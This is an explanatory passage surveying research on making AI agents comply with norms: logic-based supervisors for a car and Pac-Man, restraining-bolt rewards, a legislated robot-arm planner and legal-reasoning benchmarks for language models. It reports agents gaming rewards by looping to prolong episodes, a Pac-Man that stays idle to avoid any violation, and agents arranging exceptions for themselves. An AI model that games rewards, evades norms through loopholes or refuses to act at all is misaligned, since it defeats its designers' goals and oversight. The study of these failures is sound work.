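A theorem prover tests whether the car ought to move right by searching for an applicable rule in favour of the duty, then for applicable rules against it, and then for a way to defeat each of those. When both an ambulance and a cyclist are present, `yield` supports the duty, `spare` opposes it, and nothing defeats `spare`. The car therefore has no duty to move right, and it has a duty not to because `spare` outranks `yield`. Without that ranking, neither duty would follow. The prover's running time is proportional to the size of the theory, so it can run at every step of a game.

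A car that stays in its lane counts as fully compliant here, because the defeated norm does not count as violated. Neufeld considers this the right result for a parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital. It is too lenient for an agent whose own earlier actions created the conflict, and Neufeld leaves telling the two cases apart to future research.

### Filtering Pac-Man's moves

Pac-Man controls five actions: north, south, east, west and stop. Eating a ghost also depends on where the ghost goes, so in Boutilier's terms it is influenceable, not controllable. The researchers made it controllable by assuming the worst case. Moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is in the cell to the north or one step away from that cell. The ban on eating ghosts then becomes a ban on certain moves.

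The supervisor is a separate module that receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts at each step, works out which moves the norms forbid, and removes them from the learned program's options. The program then picks the remaining move with the highest expected score. A designer can therefore change the norms without retraining the program.

When every move is forbidden, the supervisor looks for the "lesser evil". For each move, it adds the statement that this move is obligatory and runs the theorem prover again. The move's score is the number of rules applied minus the number defeated, and the supervisor keeps the moves with the highest score. Suppose one scared ghost is directly west of Pac-Man and another is directly east, and the program has a rule for each ghost. Standing still risks eating both, while moving either way risks eating only one, so the supervisor rules out standing still.

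Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, traces the idea of violating as few norms as possible to a principle from an ancient Indian school of philosophy. The method scores each action by the number of norms it fulfils minus the number it breaks, so a designer can make one norm outrank another by entering it twice. However, compliance with some norms can offset violations of others. An action that fulfils four norms and breaks two scores 2, while one that fulfils two and breaks one scores only 1, despite breaking fewer norms. Neufeld acknowledges that there is no general proof that the method picks the action with the fewest violations.

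The first version of the supervisor also struggles when several actions would fulfil the same duty. If Pac-Man ought to leave a cell and could go north or south, the rules that link leaving to each direction can make both moves obligatory. Since he can make only one move at a time, each duty then forbids the other move. A later version checks, for each action, whether taking it would leave any duty unfulfilled. This handles the case correctly but takes more computation. (Hatschka and colleagues built a different replacement, using weak constraints.)

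### Learning to stay out of traps

A filter acts only when a forbidden move is already available. Neufeld compares an agent with such a filter to a car that drives up to private land, is blocked from entering, and has to turn back. If the car had planned its route with the rule from the start, it would have taken another road.

Neufeld's 2022 experiments therefore used the supervisor during training as well. The program learned to estimate each move's expected game score and expected penalties for violations, and it chose moves by a weighted sum of the two. The norms required Pac-Man to be "benevolent" and defined eating a ghost as a failure of benevolence. The researchers tested each program in 1,000 games on a 5 × 3 grid with one ghost, and again in a larger maze with two.

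| Program | Small grid: games won | Small grid: ghosts eaten per 1,000 games | Larger maze: games won | Larger maze: ghosts eaten per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for score only | 68.5% | 851 | 90.8% | 1,669 |
| The same, with the filter | 46.6% | 0 | 91.1% | 43 |
| Trained with penalties | 82.0% | 142 | 91.9% | 34 |
| Trained with penalties, with the filter | 86.3% | 1 | 90.4% | 21 |

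On the small grid, the filter alone stopped all ghost-eating but cut the average score from 442 to 25. Training with penalties left the average score almost unchanged, at 434, but still allowed 142 violations. Combining the two gave the highest average score, 448, with one violation. That violation came from a gap in the rules. Pac-Man ran into the ghost at the moment he ate the power pellet, so the ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move. As with the car approaching a fork in its lane, the action changed whether the norm applied.

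In the larger maze, two scared ghosts can trap Pac-Man in a corridor, and by then the program can't avoid eating one of them. Training can teach it to stay out of the corridor while it still has a choice, and Neufeld suggests this is why training with penalties did better than the filter alone. But that difference, 34 ghosts eaten against 43, could be chance, while the combination's 21 against 43 is more convincing.

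Neufeld also tested a program that ranks avoiding violations strictly above the game score. It worked as well as the weighted sum on the small grid, but in the larger maze Pac-Man stayed at his starting point, where he could not violate anything. Alcaraz's remedies for norm avoidance also rank their aims in strict order, and he tested them only in small environments.

The other result concerns a new permission to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The program kept avoiding both because its inputs recorded how many ghosts were nearby but not their colour. After Neufeld added an input for blue ghosts, the program ate 813 blue and 20 orange ghosts in 1,000 games. A learning program can follow a norm only if its inputs represent the distinctions the norm makes.

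The penalties also did not reflect fallback duties. If an agent ought to do one thing or, failing that, a second, the method penalizes doing the second as much as any other failure to do the first. A car trained this way would have no reason to stop after failing to move right.

### Why rewarding obedience backfires

Norms with deadlines or fallbacks require the program to remember what has happened. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) proposed a method named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. An authority describes the behaviour it wants in temporal logic, and the agent earns an extra reward whenever its history fits the description. The authority can add several such objectives to the agent's original task, each with its own reward. For each objective, the program stores a small record of the relevant past in the agent's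 present state, so the agent can take into account a duty that began ten steps ago when it chooses an action.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that the rewards cause trouble with conditional norms. The description "whenever the agent is at a tree, it does not cut wood" is also true when there is no tree, just as e → O r is true when there is no ambulance. The agent earns its reward on every step where it does not break the norm, so it can earn more by making the episode last longer.

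Their example is a merchant who gathers resources and sells them at a market. The merchant earns 50 points for each resource gathered and 100 for each one sold. A norm forbids taking wood, and each step that fits the norm earns a reward of r. Starting in an area with bandits, the merchant has three courses of action to compare:

| Course of action | Points from the task | Steps that earn r |
|---|---|---|
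| Gather and sell ore only | 150 | 10 |
| Gather and sell ore and wood | 300 | 9 |
| Stay with the bandits, trying in vain to escape | −50 | 15 |

Each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. The merchant leaves the wood alone only if r is greater than 103.1, and leaves the bandits only if r is less than 60. No value of r meets both conditions, and agents did get stuck in loops in the researchers' experiments.

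They solve this by penalising violations instead. Staying with the bandits then earns nothing extra, and any penalty above 103.1 for taking wood makes selling only ore the best of the three. They report that this version handles exceptions, deadlines and contrary-to-duty obligations in a larger merchant game. It still doesn't stop an agent from arranging an exception for itself, as Alcaraz's tram does by waiting until it is late.

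### Checking obligations in a model

Training and testing can miss a bad rule if the situation that exposes it never comes up. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead used Horty's stit-based obligations to check models of autonomous vehicles. The designer supplies a tree of possible futures, the actions available at each point, and a value for each future. A program can then calculate whether a formula such as "the car ought to see to it that it stops" is true in the model. The result depends on those values, which have to rank every future that matters.

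*Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems* (Shea-Blymyer, 2021) uses the cottage rules to show what this logic can and cannot express. Suppose having no fence is worth 9, a white fence 8 and a fence of another colour 7, so the owner ought to have no fence. To find what the owner ought to do given that there is a fence, the logic keeps only the actions that could lead to a fence and compares only the futures that contain one. Among those, a white fence has the highest value, so the owner ought to have a white one. The primary duty and its fallback therefore both hold in the same model.

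This fails if it is settled that there is a fence because, as in Loewer and Belzer's account, whatever is settled counts as obligatory. If the designer also keeps the rule against fences, the owner has a duty to have a fence and a duty not to, and from this contradiction any obligation follows. Shea-Blymyer concludes that the logic cannot properly express duties that nobody can fulfil, although people reason about them easily.

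A vehicle with failed brakes presents the same problem, so a reviewer has to look back to a point in the tree when the vehicle could still stop, as in Thomason's contexts of judgment. But the designer gets an answer for every future in the model, including ones that might never occur in thousands of test drives.

### A robot arm that needs permission

The newest test puts defeasible deontic logic inside a robot's planner. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, built the Legislated Planner at Cognizant AI Lab and its partner universities. In a simulation, a robot arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a 3 × 3 grid to the cell opposite its starting point. The centre cell is off limits, and a coloured sign changes what the arm may do:

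- When the sign is yellow, the cube must first go to one of two yellow cells, which serve as checkpoints.
- When the cube arrives there, the sign turns green if the cube has stayed out of the centre and red if it has not.
- A green sign permits the cube to enter the centre. A red sign requires the arm to stop.
- If the cube is in the centre without permission, it must leave.

The last duty comes from a single rule that lists two obligations in order, "stay out of the centre" and then "leave the centre". The second takes effect only once the facts show that the agent has violated the first.

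The arm controls only its pushes. Waldner and colleagues describe the sign as an outside signal that the agent doesn't control, which is true at the moment of each push. But over several pushes, the arm's actions determine whether the sign turns green or red. The arm changes which norms apply to it, as the late tram does, but here the designers intended the arm to earn the exception. Cognizant AI Lab's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026) contrasts such rules with ordinary obstacles such as walls, which mean the same thing whatever the robot did earlier.

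The planner repeats the following steps before each push:

1. It generates candidate plans of up to three pushes.
2. A world model, which is a neural network that has learned to predict the effects of actions, predicts what each push would do. Its input is a camera image and the arm's own position.
3. Programs called probes read facts from the prediction, such as the cube's position and the colour of the sign.
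4. The reasoner applies the rules to these facts.
5. The planner discards pushes that would put the cube in a forbidden place. An obligation to go somewhere changes the planner's goal instead.
6. The arm carries out the first push of the best remaining plan.

The researchers compared three agents over 400 episodes each. The "realistic" agent ignores the law. The "social" agent discards illegal pushes. The "deviant" agent penalizes each violation but accepts it if it brings the cube more than 6.7 cm closer to the goal.

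The social agent obeyed the law in 64.7% of its episodes, about 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent. It reached the goal in 66.2%, compared with 99.8% for the realistic agent and 95.8% for the deviant one. Most of its failures came from breaking the law by mistake, not from obeying it, because the sign turned red after a violation and the arm had to stop.

The social agent also responded to the sign. When it could have moved the cube into the centre, it did so in 7.4% of decisions if this was forbidden and in 53.5% if it was permitted. The cube's positions may have differed between these cases, but that is unlikely to explain the increase, because the realistic agent, which ignored the law, entered the centre less often when the sign was green (36%) than when entry was forbidden (73%).

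In a second experiment, the researchers reset the sign to white on the third step and added a rule requiring the arm to return the cube to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre at that point in 152 of 400 episodes. In 112 of those, it had been there with permission, so the change put the arm in violation without any new action on its part. Following the duty to leave the centre, the arm moved the cube out by the next step in 114 of the 152 cases. The cube returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 episodes.

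The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while planning took 12.5 seconds per push. The program also recorded which rule applied and which facts triggered it, so the researchers could tell whether a failure came from the facts or the reasoning.

### Seeing the cube in the wrong cell

Many failures came from errors in the cube's predicted position. The prediction was off by 3.1 cm on average, and in 1% of pushes the error reached 19 cm, more than the 13.3 cm width of a cell. A 9 cm cube in the exact middle of a cell has only about 2 cm to spare on each side, so a typical error can turn a legal push into a violation.

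To measure the effect of learned perception, the researchers gave another agent the same rules and planner but the true positions from the simulator. This agent obeyed the law in 93% of episodes, so relying on learned perception lowered compliance by 28 percentage points.

The social agent also derived duties from false facts. It concluded 129 times that it had to move the cube out of the centre, but in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't there. Factual detachment requires a true condition, but a program has to rely on its sensor readings. A compliance rate doesn't show this problem, since an agent that corrects an imaginary violation breaks no rule.

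Adding a safety margin, by having the planner treat the cube as 4 cm larger on each side, raised the social agent's compliance to 88.7% and helped it reach the goal more often. The margin resembles the cautious rule for Pac-Man, which forbade moves that might lead to eating a ghost. It did not cover the largest errors, and the researchers have not yet worked out how to choose its size.

### What does it mean to be in a cell?

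The second failure would remain even with perfect sensors. The rule says that the cube must not be in the centre cell, but a planner needs to know which part of the cube counts and when. The rule could concern the cube's midpoint or its whole area, and it could apply throughout a push or only when the cube comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues scored the same episodes in all four ways. The table gives the share of episodes in which each agent obeyed the ban on the centre cell:

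| Agent | Midpoint, at rest | Midpoint, whole path | Whole cube, at rest | Whole cube, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 97.8% | 94.8% | 83.3% | 65.5% |
| Deviant | 68.0% | 55.7% | 49.7% | 44.8% |
| Realistic | 35.2% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 11.3% |

The social agent's compliance is either nearly perfect or less than two-thirds, depending on the reading. The last two columns show that in about 18% of its episodes, the cube entered the centre only while moving. The planner sees the cube only when it is at rest, so it could not have detected these violations.

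The researchers rescored the episodes without running them again. An agent that had to keep only the cube's midpoint out of the centre might push the cube closer to the edge, so its actual compliance could differ from the table's figures. The researchers propose that whoever drafts a rule should also specify how to measure it. Neufeld's constitutive norm "moving within 1 m of another object counts as unsafe" is one such definition, though it does not specify whether the metre is measured from the car's centre or its bumper.

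### What a dozen rules leave out

The Legislated Planner has 12 rules, and the basic Pac-Man game has one duty plus some definitions. The designers wrote the rules and built the world to fit them, so every relevant fact has a symbol. A traffic code uses words such as "reasonable" and applies to objects it doesn't list. The ghosts' missing colours show that even a simple norm can depend on facts absent from a program's inputs. More rules also create more possible conflicts, since 12 rules form 66 pairs and 500 form almost 125,000. Nobody has tested whether a designer could rank that many correctly by hand.

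These tests also fix the agent's powers in advance. Pac-Man cannot switch off the supervisor, and the arm cannot repaint the sign or show it a false position, because the simulator sets the colour from the cube's true history. The tests therefore provide no evidence about an agent that finds an unlisted way to change the facts its duties depend on. The other participants are limited too, since ghosts that wander at random don't learn that a vegan Pac-Man is harmless. Drivers, however, might learn to cut in on a car that always gives way.

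A limited number of tests can also miss rare failures. A program that eats no ghosts in 1,000 games could still have a true rate of about three ghosts per 1,000 games, which would be acceptable in a game but far too high for a car near cyclists. In the arm's simulation, the researchers also locked the cube's rotation to simplify the engineering, and they expect a physical robot to fail in ways that the simulation does not show.

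### Language models that judge cases

Tests of language models use real rules instead of a dozen invented ones. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks drawn from US federal tax law, airline baggage policies, immigration appeals and state housing law. Each task gives a model the rules, the facts of a case and a question, such as whether Alice's total tax exemption for 2015 is $4,000. The tax rules are more than 70 times as long as the typical description of a case, so much of the difficulty is finding the right provisions.

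The models did poorly on a selection of hard cases. The best result for calculating taxes was 44.4%, from OpenAI's o3, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way because the set has only 35 cases. On yes-or-no housing questions, the best score was about 47 out of 100 on a measure that weights both answers equally.

In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) gave models the rules as a file they could search with software tools, instead of putting everything in the prompt. With one set of tools, GPT-5.2 improved from 30% to 60% on the hard tax calculations and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 36% to 54%, but the smaller open model Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%. Part of such a drop may be due to the time limit, since answers that took longer than ten minutes counted as wrong. The two GPT models tested ran with their reasoning setting turned off and have since been replaced by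 newer models, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best current systems can do.

Both studies test how well a model judges a case, which van der Torre and Tan call diagnosis, and not how well it chooses what to do. The model can decide which part of the statute to read next, but every fact about Alice is fixed before it starts, so it never has to work out which facts she could still change. *DAR* describes the benchmark as reasoning "from the outside" about a specific case.

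The baggage cases could be adapted to test decisions. At present, the model is given the passenger's ticket and the details of each bag, and calculates the fee. In a new version, the passenger could still be at home, with the ticket fixed but the bags not yet packed, and the model would have to advise how to pack them for the lowest fee. Dou and colleagues have published a reference program for every case, which a tester could adapt to calculate the fee for each way of packing and check the model's advice.
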